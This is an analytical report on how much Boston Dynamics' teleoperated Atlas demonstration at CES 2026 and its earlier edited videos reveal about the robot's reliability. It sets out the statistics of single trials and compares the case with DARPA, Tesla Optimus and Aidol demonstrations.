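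Atlas can use the same controller when it operates autonomously. In the company's manipulation research, a large behavior model (a neural network trained on recorded examples) replaces the operator and sends the same kinds of targets 30 times a second. The software that keeps Atlas balanced can stay the same. A teleoperated walk is therefore evidence of the robot's balance, but not of its ability to decide where to go.

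No source says which method the engineer used on stage. Crowe mentions a headset and a tablet, but only as ways to control the product Atlas. When he called the demonstration "teleoperated", he could have meant the word in its general sense. The Associated Press report on WBUR names no device. Neither report says whether the gestures were recorded in advance.

The movements themselves narrow down the possibilities:

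| Movement | Could an operator act it out in a headset? | Plausible control on stage |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up from the floor | No, a person's hips don't bend that way | A prepared routine that the engineer started |
| Walking | Yes, with trackers on the feet | Steering commands, or copied steps |
| Waving | Yes | A prepared gesture, or a copied one |
| Full turns of head, hands and torso | No | A prepared routine, or a separate control such as a button |
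| Arm swing towards the blue robot | Yes | A prepared gesture, or a copied one |

The engineer might have worn a headset and still pressed a button for the movements that a human body can't make. A simpler explanation is that the engineer steered the walk with a tablet or handset and started the other movements from a menu. This is a guess, but it fits everything the reporters saw, would need less equipment, and would let the engineer wait for the presenters to finish a sentence before making Atlas wave. Footage of the engineer at work could show which device it was, but probably not whether someone had recorded the wave beforehand.

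## What had the earlier videos shown, and what did they leave out?

Long before CES 2026, people were asking how much help Atlas got from an operator. AP's 2018 article *Boston Dynamics' scary robot videos*, which draws partly on interviews with former employees, reports that an engineer with a remote control usually guided the company's robots from nearby, off camera. One former employee called the videos accurate records of the robots' "best trials" and said staff also shared reels of the falls among themselves.

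Marc Raibert credits YouTube with making the company famous. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert*, he remembers interviewing a salesman from a company with good products that nobody had heard of. Everybody knew Boston Dynamics, the salesman pointed out, but it had no products at all. These are ten of the best-known Atlas videos up to November 2026:

| Released | Robot | What Atlas did |
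|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Hydraulic Atlas | Jumped between boxes and did a backflip |
| October 2018 | Hydraulic Atlas | Jumped over a log and bounded up high steps |
| September 2019 | Hydraulic Atlas | Performed handstands, rolls and twisting jumps |
| August 2021 | Two hydraulic robots | Ran an obstacle course and did backflips side by side |
| April 2024 | Prototype Atlas | Got up from the floor |
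| December 2024 | Prototype Atlas | Did a backflip in a Santa suit |
| March 2025 | Prototype Atlas | Walked, ran, crawled and tried breakdancing |
| February 2026 | Prototype Atlas | Went from a cartwheel into a backflip |
| May 2026 | Product Atlas | Carried a small refrigerator |
| November 2026 | Experimental Atlas on wheels | Jumped and spun through a full circle |

### What viewers can't see in an edited video

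Robot makers rarely show their humanoids live, partly because a fumble attracts unwanted attention, and they prefer videos in which they can edit out the failings, according to the Associated Press report on WBUR. An edited video can leave out several things:

- **The number of takes.** A successful take looks the same whether it was the first attempt or the fiftieth.
- **Resets.** Between two shots, people can put the robot back at its starting point, repair it, change its software or bring in another robot. A cut can also join parts of different takes.
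- **The operator.** Someone outside the picture may be steering the robot, or may only have pressed a start button.
- **The speed.** An editor can make slow work such as sorting parts look brisk. This is harder with a jump, because gravity determines how fast the robot falls. At double speed, it would seem to fall with four times the normal acceleration.

If the footage is genuine, the robot must have made each movement at least once, so its motors and joints were capable of it. That alone was news in 2017, and Guizzo admits in *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Shows Off Parkour Skills* that he first took the backflip for computer animation. A continuous shot is stronger evidence than a series of short ones, because the robot must have done the whole sequence without a repair or a reset.

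A live audience also sees a robot's failures. In the same year as the backflip video, Atlas fell off a stage during a presentation at a congress, according to Digital Trends' *Boston Dynamics shows off Atlas robot doing parkour in new video*. This is another reason to think that "for the first time ever in public" at CES did not refer to every robot named Atlas.

### The hydraulic robot's stunts

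Boston Dynamics' parkour video of October 2018 started an argument about what the company was leaving out. In the video, Atlas jumped over a log and then up steps 40 centimetres high without breaking its pace. The company wrote in the video's description that the robot used a camera and visible markers to locate itself, so it was sensing its position, but on a course that people had prepared.

Axios' *Boston Dynamics’ inscrutable robots* (2018) collects complaints about the company's videos. Hal Hodson, a technology reporter for The Economist, doubted that Atlas could find its way out of a random hotel room, but thought the public couldn't be blamed for believing it could. He suggested that companies state how many runs each video took and explain what the robot perceived. Jack Clark, a former journalist then at OpenAI, said that Boston Dynamics had spent years publishing videos while refusing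 interviews and technical questions.

Within hours, Raibert told the audience at a Wired magazine event that the videos didn't show "the average behavior or the typical behavior". He called them a target for what the robots should do. Wired reported that the parkour video had taken more than 20 tries.

Raibert later gave a much higher number, saying on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a video of Atlas climbing three big steps took 109 tries over about six weeks. This is probably the same video. If so, the lower figure may count only attempts made after filming began, but neither source explains the difference.

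The engineers kept changing the program during those six weeks, and Raibert says that once the robot had managed the climb, it succeeded a high percentage of the time. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that Atlas had a 1-in-109 chance of getting up the steps, and he rejects the idea that the company was "cheating by just showing the best one". Some failures had little to do with climbing, such as when the robot collapsed as soon as someone told it to start, or when a part broke and sprayed oil. The final success rate would have been more useful to viewers than the number of tries, but Raibert didn't give one.

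Boston Dynamics did publish a success rate with the gymnastics video the following year. The caption, quoted in CTV News' *Rise of the robots* (2019), gave it as about 80 per cent. The company also explained there that software had worked out the movements in advance and that a model predictive controller then followed them. The figure probably means that about one performance in five failed, though the company didn't define success.

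That routine was scripted, and so was the robots' dance to "Do You Love Me?". Atlas constantly corrected its balance and posture in both, but it didn't sense its surroundings. Raibert says that in nearly all of the company's dances, the robot follows a fixed timetable once someone presses "go", without watching or listening.

### The obstacle course of 2021

In the August 2021 video, Atlas was now using a depth camera to guide its movements, though the video looked much like the earlier ones. Engineers gave the robot a rough map of the course and told it which stunt to do where. It then located each obstacle, chose a suitable movement from a library of prepared ones and adjusted it. According to Boston Dynamics, if someone had moved a box half a metre to the side, Atlas would have found it and jumped there. If the box had been too far away to find, the robot would have stopped.

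Atlas therefore chose where to put its feet but not what to do next. According to Futurism, Benjamin Stephens, who led the work on the robot's controls, said in a companion video that the performance was "kind of a choreographed routine", like a skateboard video. Hackaday's *Boston Dynamics Atlas Dynamic Duo Tackles Obstacle Course* (2021) points out that this kind of progress is hard to see in a demonstration video. So viewers could miss an advance as easily as a failure, and needed the company's written explanation to notice the advance.

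Screen Rant describes the finished video as one continuous shot. Two Boston Dynamics articles describe the failed runs that preceded it. According to *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, in two of the first four runs one of the robots fell at the vault, where it had to swing itself over a beam. On the fifth, a hose burst in a robot's left knee, and the robot staggered a few steps and collapsed in a pool of pink hydraulic fluid. A technician replaced the hose, and the robots wobbled through several more runs before they produced the nearly perfect one that the company used.

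The engineers also studied the data and changed the code after each run, so the robots in the final video ran slightly different software from the ones that fell. The company kept a spare robot ready in case of a long repair.

Boston Dynamics' *Leaps, Bounds, and Backflips* puts the vault's success rate at about half. The routine lasted almost 90 seconds, and Stephens explained that the small chance of failure in each movement adds up. After one otherwise excellent run, a robot stumbled slightly as it pumped its arm in celebration. Few viewers would have noticed, but the team decided to replace the gesture with one it had already tested.

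The company also released a reel of the falls, which PC Gamer's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot failing at parkour is strangely humbling* describes. Someone who watched only the finished video could easily have thought that Atlas vaulted reliably, but the company had published enough to show that it didn't. It was much more open than it had been three years earlier, when reporters complained about its silence.

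Boston Dynamics was similarly open about the 2023 video in which Atlas delivers a bag of tools on a mock building site. It wrote that in trial runs of the final somersault, the robot kept getting tangled in its own limbs. Stephens added that humanoids were still a "long way off" from routinely doing dirty and dangerous jobs.

### The electric robot before CES

Boston Dynamics included failures in its April 2024 farewell video for the hydraulic Atlas. The robot walked into a lift door, fell down stairs and struggled to put a box on a shelf, according to the BBC's *Bye, robot*. The next day, the company introduced the electric prototype in a video of less than 40 seconds. That video had nearly five million views when OODAloop's *Humanoid robots are learning to fall well* (2024) covered it.

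The prototype got up from the floor in the same strange way that the CES audience later saw. Robert Playter told IEEE Spectrum, in *Boston Dynamics’ Robert Playter on the New Atlas*, that engineers had noticed the new joints made this possible and that the company wanted to share its excitement. His explanation sounds more playful than the one an engineer gave in December 2025, which was about sensors and safe falls. Both explanations can be true, since the team may have found the movement by playing around and kept it because it worked.

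It is unclear what an operator did in that first video. Demaitre (2024), in *Boston Dynamics debuts electric version of Atlas humanoid robot*, notes that people often teleoperated Spot and Atlas at the time. The article also includes a new video of Atlas handling car parts, but it shows the hydraulic version that the company had just retired. Viewers could easily credit one version of Atlas with something another had done, as they could at CES two years later.

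Popular Science's *Boston Dynamics wishes you a merry terrifying robot Christmas in new video* mentions a 2024 video in which the prototype autonomously moved engine covers between containers in a mock factory. The Christmas video, the article's main subject, is much weaker evidence. In it, Atlas does a backflip in a Santa suit and lands perfectly. This proves that the electric robot was powerful enough for a backflip, but the shot begins only moments before the jump, so viewers can't tell how many attempts came before it or who gave the command.

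The March 2025 video lasted a minute and was less polished. The robot walked and ran easily but crawled stiffly, and its sweeping leg movements "could use some work", according to Popular Science's *Humanoid robots are breakdancing, with mixed results*. Atlas had learned these movements from recordings of people and from animations, according to the video's description (Boston Dynamics' *Walk, Run, Crawl, RL Fun*), so they were still prepared in advance.

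Training in simulation also means that a small number of real takes can follow an enormous amount of practice. RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) reports that each movement needed about 150 million simulator runs. Many of the hydraulic Atlas's failures happened in front of a camera, while most of the prototype's happened in simulation, where there was nothing to repair and no fall to film.

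In another 2025 video, Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute (2025) showed Atlas handling objects under the control of a large behavior model.

### Videos since CES

The prototype's last big stunt video came out a month after the stage demonstration. Robohub's *Atlas Airborne* (2026) lists it under 8 February. In a post quoted by Gulf News' *Boston Dynamics humanoid robot showcases full-body control*, Boston Dynamics wrote that its engineers had "made one final push" to test the limits of the robot's movement.

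*Boston Dynamics' new Atlas humanoid robot pulls off backflip with cartwheel* (Sebayang, 2026) describes a video in which Atlas turned a cartwheel straight into a backflip and kept its balance. The company also included failed attempts. Atlas could usually catch itself when it fell during the acrobatics, but it did worse when running fast. On one attempt it crashed onto its face and lost several parts, and on another it ran into some pallets. In a separate clip from January, part of a hand flew off as Atlas landed a backflip, according to Notebookcheck.

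The same model of robot that had looked flawless in the ballroom fell in these videos, but during much harder movements. The falls therefore don't mean that the prototype was likely to fall while walking across a stage, though they do show that it still had clear limits at about the time the audience saw it.

The public got its first good look at the product version of Atlas moving in May 2026. It lifted an unplugged refrigerator weighing 50 pounds (23 kilograms), carried it to a table, set it down gently and stepped aside so a researcher could take out a drink. TechRadar's *'We have not seen the limits of what Atlas can do'* (2026) reports that Atlas did this perfectly by the time the team ran the program on the real robot. That makes the process sound smoother than it was, because the engineers adjust the training after testing on it.

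The company released a second video about the training on the same day. Atlas again performed a prepared behavior, but it had to cope with some variation. Robotics 24/7's *Behind the scenes of how Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid robot* quotes an explanation that focuses on how the robot adapts as the refrigerator settles between its torso, arms and hands. Handling a refrigerator this way is closer to factory work than a somersault is, but still far from picking out unfamiliar parts.

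In November 2026 Boston Dynamics put Atlas on wheels to test whether its motors could sustain high force and speed through turns and hard braking. The video runs for 2 minutes and 50 seconds. The engineers combined reinforcement learning with older, model-based control, according to an article quoted in Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026). The company doesn't plan to sell this version.

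The Korea Times reported that the spinning jump succeeded on the first attempt, which here means the first on the real robot. That is plausible after so much simulated practice, but a video of a successful jump can't prove that there were no earlier failures.

The company now publishes footage of falls almost routinely, but reports on the electric robot's videos don't give success rates like the 80 per cent of 2019 or the half of 2021. The footage shows that the robot sometimes fails, but nobody outside the company can work out how often without a count of all the runs.

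### Parkour and useful work

At CES, Playter played down the famous stunts. "We were doing 'YouTube-video parkour' 10 years ago," he told a panel on AI in the physical world, as quoted in Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026). "The hard stuff is useful work." The parkour video had come out a little over seven years earlier, so he was rounding up.

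Playter had a commercial reason to say this, because his company was launching a factory robot that week, but the company's record supports him. The hydraulic Atlas had learned to do backflips by 2017, yet it still had trouble putting a box on a shelf in its farewell video. On a parkour course, the obstacles stay roughly where the engineers expect them, and the robot needs to succeed only once on camera, however many times it falls beforehand. In a factory, parts arrive in different positions and every failure delays the work. Playter had told IEEE Spectrum in 2024 that nobody had yet proved a humanoid could handle any one of a thousand different parts.

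## What can one clean live run prove?

A clean live run is better evidence than an edited video, because the company can't choose the best attempt afterwards. But one success is compatible with a wide range of failure rates. The arithmetic below shows both points with illustrative success rates, since nobody outside the companies knows the real one.

### Many takes or one

Suppose a robot gets through a routine with probability *p* each time, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one clean take in *n* attempts is

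1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A robot that succeeds only one time in ten (*p* = 0.1) has a 96% chance of producing at least one clean take if the crew films 30 attempts, but a 10% chance of getting through a single live show.

Over 30 attempts, a good robot that succeeds 95% of the time is almost certain to produce a clean video, but the poor robot very probably will too. The good robot is only about 1.04 times as likely to produce one, so the video hardly helps a viewer tell them apart. In a single live run, however, the good robot is 9.5 times as likely to succeed as the poor one.

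Real attempts aren't independent. Engineers change the program between takes, as they did during the six weeks of work on the step-climbing video, so *p* usually rises. A live show also involves some selection, because Hyundai could have played a film instead if rehearsals had gone badly. Its advance notice made this harder, although showing the motionless blue model would arguably have satisfied it.

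### How little one success settles

If the true success rate were below 5%, a clean first run would happen less than one time in 20. By a common statistical convention, that is unlikely enough to rule such rates out, so 5% is the "95% lower bound" after one success in one trial. After *n* successes in a row, the bound is 0.05^(1/*n*):

| Clean runs in a row | Lowest success rate still compatible with them |
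|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

The 5% means that someone who knew nothing else about Atlas could rule out very little after watching it once. It is not an estimate of how often the robot succeeds. People had other evidence, including the repeated walking trials that Sleiman and colleagues reported for the prototype, and those trials are better evidence about its walking than the show was.

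Other methods give somewhat different numbers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials because it uses a stricter two-sided bound. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, an approximation whose lower end is *n*/(*n* + 3.84) when all *n* trials succeed. That gives 72% after ten successes and 21% after one. The approximation is crude for a single trial, but even 21% would be far too low for a factory robot.

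Atlas took many steps without falling, but even if each step counts as a separate trial, the walk is evidence only against frequent falls. If "several minutes" means three minutes of walking, a robot that fell once a minute on average, at random moments, would still get through without falling about 5% of the time. So the walk rules out a robot that falls more often than about once a minute, but not one that falls every two minutes. By the same reasoning, it would take about 24 hours of walking without a fall to support an average of eight hours between falls, or one fall per shift.

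Even this is generous, because it assumes that each moment on stage was an independent test. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated when they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation, and every moment of the stage walk shared all three. For example, a floor that suited the robot at the first step probably suited it at the hundredth.

Researchers make the same point about their own robots. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis on humanoids that open doors, reports no failures in its repeated tests but says the system is not 100% reliable. The tests left out walking through the doorway because the walking was unreliable and a fall could have damaged the robot beyond repair before other experiments were finished. Long runs of trials are rare for humanoids partly because a failure can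 end the experiment.

### What the decision to go live tells us

Boston Dynamics had presumably rehearsed the routine many times, so it knew much more than the audience about how often Atlas failed. Its decision to perform in front of reporters with that knowledge may be better evidence of the robot's reliability than the performance itself.

The argument can be made more exact. Let *G* be what the companies gain from a clean live show compared with playing a film, and *L* what they lose if the robot falls. If they care only about the average outcome, going live makes sense when

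*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If a fall would hurt the companies nine times as much as a clean show would help them, they should go live only if they think the chance of success is above 90%. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%. The real ratio is unknown, but a fall at a product launch would probably have been damaging. Two months earlier, a Russian humanoid had drawn unwanted attention by falling on its face, according to an Associated Press report carried by WBUR.

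The Russian case also counts against the argument, since that robot's makers had decided to go on stage too. Companies can misjudge their chances or accept poor odds. A fall isn't always a disaster, either. Digital Trends reported that the audience loved it when an earlier Atlas tripped over at a conference, though people may forgive a research machine more easily than one about to go on sale.

In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, Nakajima (2026) doubts that reputation is enough to keep demonstrations honest. She argues that a misleading video brings in funding and job applicants at once, while any damage is uncertain and comes later. This applies less to a fall on stage, which everyone sees immediately, but fully to the role of the operator, because a company loses little if viewers wrongly assume that the robot is acting alone.

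So the decision to go live probably means that the companies expected this routine to succeed on this floor with this engineer at the controls. Each of those conditions made success easier.

Rehearsal lets a team find and remove weak moments, as Boston Dynamics did in 2021 when it replaced a gesture that had made a robot stumble. The result can be a very reliable routine on a robot that is much less reliable at anything else. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how much familiar surroundings can matter. One policy for folding a shirt with two robot arms succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from one set of starting positions, but failed in all eight runs from the same positions after someone reorganised the laboratory. If its true success rate had still been 65%, eight failures in eight runs would happen about once in 4,400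 such tests. Walking across a flat floor is probably less sensitive to such changes, particularly if the policy uses no cameras, but the example is a good reason not to assume that a success rate on stage will hold in a factory.

The floor was flat, and the team could inspect it beforehand. Nobody in the reports pushed the robot or put anything in its way. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes a harsher test on a four-legged Unitree Go2. The researchers repeatedly swing a 500-gram steel ball on a pendulum from a fixed height into the standing robot, following a test method that the standards body ASTM is still developing. The robot's posture varies slightly each time even though its feet start in the same place, so one hit isn't enough to determine how stable it is.

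The routine was easy by the prototype's standards. The robot didn't jump or carry anything, and the reports don't mention running. Getting up from the floor was probably the hardest part, and the robot could lie down again if that went wrong.

The operator could also avoid trouble by slowing down, skipping a spin or keeping away from the edge, and an audience that doesn't know the plan can't notice a missing gesture. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on training robots with human corrections, keeps its test runs separate from the runs in which people help. Operators step in before a mistake becomes irrecoverable and sometimes interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded, so counting every correction as a failure makes the robot look worse than it is. Nobody published any corrections from the stage demonstration, and omitting them would overstate the robot's ability.

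The show was harder than a laboratory demonstration in one respect, because Atlas had to work at a fixed time. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a dissertation that draws on work with humanoids from four manufacturers, calls hardware reliability and availability "persistent bottlenecks" throughout that research. Atlas passed a small test of both by being ready when the presenter called it, although the team may have had a spare robot backstage, as it did for the 2021 parkour video.

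### Which parts of maturity the walk bears on

A factory manager would need to know, at a minimum, whether a humanoid walks reliably, works autonomously, handles objects, keeps going for a whole shift, is safe near people and is worth its price. A robot can do well on some of these and poorly on others, so calling it "mature" means little without specifying which ones.

The stage run is mainly evidence about walking. It adds a public success to the company's own evidence that the prototype can get up, walk and turn on a flat floor, but it is almost no evidence of how rarely the robot falls. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that customers need a robot to work 99.9% of the time. By his estimate, reaching that takes at least ten years of steady improvement after the first laboratory demonstrations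 of the task, and each further nine takes another ten. This is a rule of thumb from one long career, not a measurement, and Brooks now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots. Still, it is hard to dispute his underlying point that customers don't have the help engineers give a robot during a demonstration.

The run doesn't show whether Atlas can act autonomously, because a person was steering it. It also doesn't show whether Atlas can manipulate objects, since no reporter saw it pick anything up. The sorting task at Hyundai's stand later that week is the relevant evidence for both.

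**Endurance** depends partly on battery life, but *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a proposed set of design principles, also stresses average time between failures and average repair time. A three-minute run is a little over 1% of the four hours that Boston Dynamics gives for the product version's battery. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reports that every limb can be replaced in under five minutes. If so, a breakdown might interrupt a factory's work only briefly, but testing that would require a product Atlas that had failed or been deliberately broken.

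**Safety near people** is a harder problem for a walking robot than for most industrial machines. A robot arm bolted to the floor can stop when something goes wrong, but a humanoid has to keep balancing, so a power failure or a small disturbance can make it fall on someone nearby. Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots* describes this as a major theme of *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), in which a study group at IEEE, the engineers' association, calls for new ways to test and measure stability. In June 2026, ISO, the international standards organisation, still had only a committee draft of safety requirements for industrial robots that balance actively.

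In a talk four months before CES, Brooks described "human-safe adult sized two legged walking platforms" as still "coming along" rather than ready for use (*Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, 2025). Atlas walking without a fall is mildly reassuring, but the demonstration didn't test what would happen to a bystander if it fell.

The stage run gives no information about cost. The Decoder reports that the company expects most customers to earn back their investment within two years. That depends on how much work the robot does per hour and how often someone has to help it, since a robot that needed its own pilot would save very little labour.

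### What a proper test would report

Several groups have recently set out what researchers should report about a robot test. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask researchers to define success in advance, state the number of runs and the starting conditions, report statistical uncertainty, and describe the failures. Defining success matters because observers can disagree about the same run. When three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down, two called the run a failure and one called it a success.

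These demands are familiar to Boston Dynamics. Most of the researchers behind them work at Toyota Research Institute, the company's partner in training Atlas to handle objects. The institute's LBM team later applied similar methods in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The team ran 1,800 real-world trials of robots doing jobs such as coring an apple, with 50 runs for each combination of task, policy and test condition. The trials were in random order, and the evaluators didn't know which policy was running, so they couldn't favour one.

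The number of runs needed depends on the question. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that when a robot succeeds half the time, ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way, and recommends at least 100 trials to reduce this to about 10. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also arrives at 100 trials for tests on real robots. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy.

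Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that laboratories usually run only 10 to 60 trials, because someone has to reset the scene after each one. They warn against adding trials to an ordinary statistical test until the result looks good, which biases the result. Filming until one take works is an extreme version of this. Their own method allows early stopping without the bias and needs up to 32% fewer trials than comparable methods. Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials even more. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison that took 80 trials with pass-or-fail scores and 18 with graded ones.

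For factory work, the time between interventions may be a more useful measure than the success rate. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes tests in which a robot repeats a task continuously, typically for an hour. The researchers count how much work it completes and log an intervention whenever the robot runs out of time or a person has to stop it.

Very little of this information is available for the stage demonstration:

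| What a test report would give | What is public about the stage demonstration |
|---|---|
| A definition of success, set in advance | Nothing; "appeared flawless" was a reporter's impression |
| Number of attempts | One in public; the number of rehearsals is unknown |
| Starting conditions | Lying on a stage; no details of the floor or preparations |
| Interventions | A person piloted throughout; no record of commands or corrections |
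| Running time | "Several minutes", possibly with a break |
| Confidence interval | None; one success alone gives a lower bound of 5% |
| Failures | None reported on stage; any in rehearsal are unknown |

A full scientific evaluation would be too much to expect at a press event, and companies have few agreed tests to use. The Robot Report describes a proposal by NIST, the US government's standards institute, for a small set of walking and handling tasks that every commercial humanoid should be able to do. Such a set would at least let buyers compare machines.

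A plain statement about the operator would be easy to make, and there is evidence that audiences need one. Nakajima showed robot videos to 9,341 people in six countries. Without any explanation, they judged correctly whether a person was remotely controlling the robot only 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. A short disclosure raised this by 2.9 percentage points and slightly reduced the tendency to overestimate what the robots could do. The effect is small, and people watching a live show may judge differently. Nakajima suggests a permanent label in the corner of a video, or a statement in the first line of its caption or press release. She did the research at the institute that Marc Raibert runs, so the proposal comes from close to Boston Dynamics. The company's press release for CES had no such statement.

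Boston Dynamics could publish the number of rehearsals almost as easily. If it had reported 40 full rehearsals with two falls, for example, the Wilson interval for that routine's success rate would be about 83% to 99%. That would be far more informative than the show. The company published a similar figure with its 2019 gymnastics video.

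## How have other live humanoid demonstrations gone?

The Atlas stage demonstration went more smoothly than many well-known live humanoid shows, but Atlas also had an easier task than most of the robots that failed. These cases can't establish a general failure rate for humanoids, because falls attract far more attention than uneventful walks. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that one video of robots falling at a 2015 DARPA contest drew 1.4 million views within a month. The cases are more useful for learning what goes wrong in public and how openly makers talk about their operators.

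### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was probably the hardest public test that any robot named Atlas has faced. DARPA set the tasks with disasters such as the Fukushima nuclear accident in mind. University and company teams wrote the software, and several, including MIT, ran it on hydraulic Atlas robots built by Boston Dynamics.

At the trials in December 2013, cables powered the robots and safety lines caught those that fell, Robohub reported. At the finals in June 2015, DARPA gave each team an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing steps. The robots now carried their own power and often had a poor connection to their operators. Ten of the 23 teams still earned more than half the points, up from three of 16 at the trials, by Robohub's count.

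The finals were also full of failures. *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* (Knight, 2015) describes advanced rescue robots that couldn't get past a doorknob, and NPR (2015) reported dozens of falls over two days. On the first day, people used a gantry to hoist fallen robots back onto their feet, but CHIMP, a tracked robot from Carnegie Mellon University, was the only one to get up by itself, according to IEEE Spectrum.

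No two-legged robot that fell got up again. Atkeson and colleagues, whose own team used an Atlas, write that the robot was too top-heavy and its arms too weak to get up reliably. Its head could only nod, and they would have liked it to turn as well. In Las Vegas, the prototype got up from the floor and swiveled its head. Both movements addressed weaknesses of the earlier machine, though they looked like showmanship.

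Operators and software shared control of the robots at the finals, much as they probably did with Atlas on stage. Operators picked out objects in camera images and could correct the planned footsteps, while software handled balance and most of the walking. Atkeson and colleagues conclude that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous.

Operator errors were also a major source of failure, and each of the top six teams made one that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Two of those teams used Atlas: IHMC, from Florida, which came second, and MIT, which came sixth. The pilot in Las Vegas had an easier job, because he or she was near the robot and was not racing against the clock. Small surprises also caused problems. The winning team, KAIST of South Korea, struggled with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and another robot fell after its software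 misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres.

Yet one hydraulic Atlas didn't fall at all in the finals. Its team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, decided not to rush and finished its first run about 30 seconds before the hour was up. When the software detected that the robot was pushing itself off balance, it froze the robot so that the operator could step in. Going a few minutes without a fall in 2026 was therefore not new for a robot named Atlas, since one had stayed upright for most of an hour on a much harder course in 2015.

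The closest parallel to the CES performance is a victory lap at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which showed that even an easy, prepared movement can fail when the hardware is in poor condition. IHMC had programmed its Atlas with celebrations, and after its second run the operators had it walk in a circle. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* reports that falls the previous day had damaged the robot's hip, and it lurched to one side and fell.

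Research teams had published many convincing robot videos, but most robots did badly when someone else controlled the test, a contrast that troubled Atkeson and colleagues. Hyundai and Boston Dynamics controlled the test at CES themselves, so the stage demonstration can't show how Atlas would perform in a test controlled by someone else.

### Tesla's robots and their operators

An early prototype of Tesla's humanoid Optimus walked, turned and waved on stage at a company event on 30 September 2022, more than three years before Atlas did the same in Las Vegas. O'Brien (2022) describes the prototype moving "slowly and awkwardly" and says three men had to carry a newer version onto the stage. The two shows differed in how well the robots moved, since the Associated Press described Atlas's walk as fluid.

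On 10 October 2024, Tesla let guests at a film studio in Burbank, California, mix with several Optimus robots, which poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors. Employees oversaw many of these interactions and controlled some of the robots' abilities remotely, according to a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the robots walked without outside control. Walking was also the main skill that Atlas displayed on stage, so if the sources were right, Tesla's robots could already do that without a pilot in 2024.

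Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, didn't mention the operators in his webcast remarks. A video that apparently came from the event shows a robot bartender telling guests it was "assisted by a human". Gene Munster, who runs an investment firm, later wrote that the robots had fooled him. Dan Ives, a financial analyst, came away thinking that such a robot was "potentially much closer to a reality" than people had assumed. Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reports that Tesla responded to the controversy a week after the event by boasting of the robot's capabilities in a video.

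One of Bloomberg's sources said Tesla used operators because Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks beforehand, which left the engineers no time to get the software ready. Companies may therefore use a pilot because they are short of time, even for a task the robot could learn to do alone. The Tesla case makes it plausible that Atlas had a pilot only for the show, as Jackowski said, but it is not evidence that this was true. He was at least more open than Musk, since he acknowledged the pilot on the day.

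Another Optimus fell over at a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025. While handing out water bottles, it knocked some off a desk, raised both hands towards its head and toppled backwards. Some viewers thought that an operator had taken off a virtual-reality headset while the robot was still copying their movements. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) makes clear that this is speculation, and Tesla didn't immediately respond to questions. Musk had said that nobody was controlling Optimus when it did kung fu at a film premiere two months earlier. That could be true even if someone was steering the robot in Miami, so a company needs to disclose the operator's role at each event.

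### Falls in front of an audience

The fall in Russia that the Associated Press mentioned in its report on Atlas happened in Moscow on 11 November 2025. A humanoid named Aidol hobbled onto a conference stage to the theme from *Rocky*, with two people beside it. It tried to wave, lost its balance and fell over, according to Meduza's *Russia's AI robot stumbles and falls on its face in debut appearance* (2025). Staff rushed to hide it behind black curtains, according to Euronews' *Russia's first AI-powered humanoid robot AIDOL collapses during its onstage debut* (2025). Aidol later came back and stayed on its feet with help.

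Vladimir Vitukhin, who runs the company behind Aidol, told journalists that the robot's cameras were sensitive to lighting and that the hall was dark. He also mentioned a possible malfunction. The problem may have been more basic, since the head of a Russian technology coalition had warned earlier that the developers had invested little in the robot's walking, according to Meduza. Neither outlet reports whether anyone was steering Aidol.

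Aidol is a useful comparison because it attempted much the same thing as Atlas eight weeks earlier. Aidol lost its balance while Atlas stayed upright, though both robots waved. The Atlas prototype's published walking policies use no cameras, so a dark hall should not affect them. But Aidol's developers had apparently neglected walking, so doing better than Aidol is a low standard.

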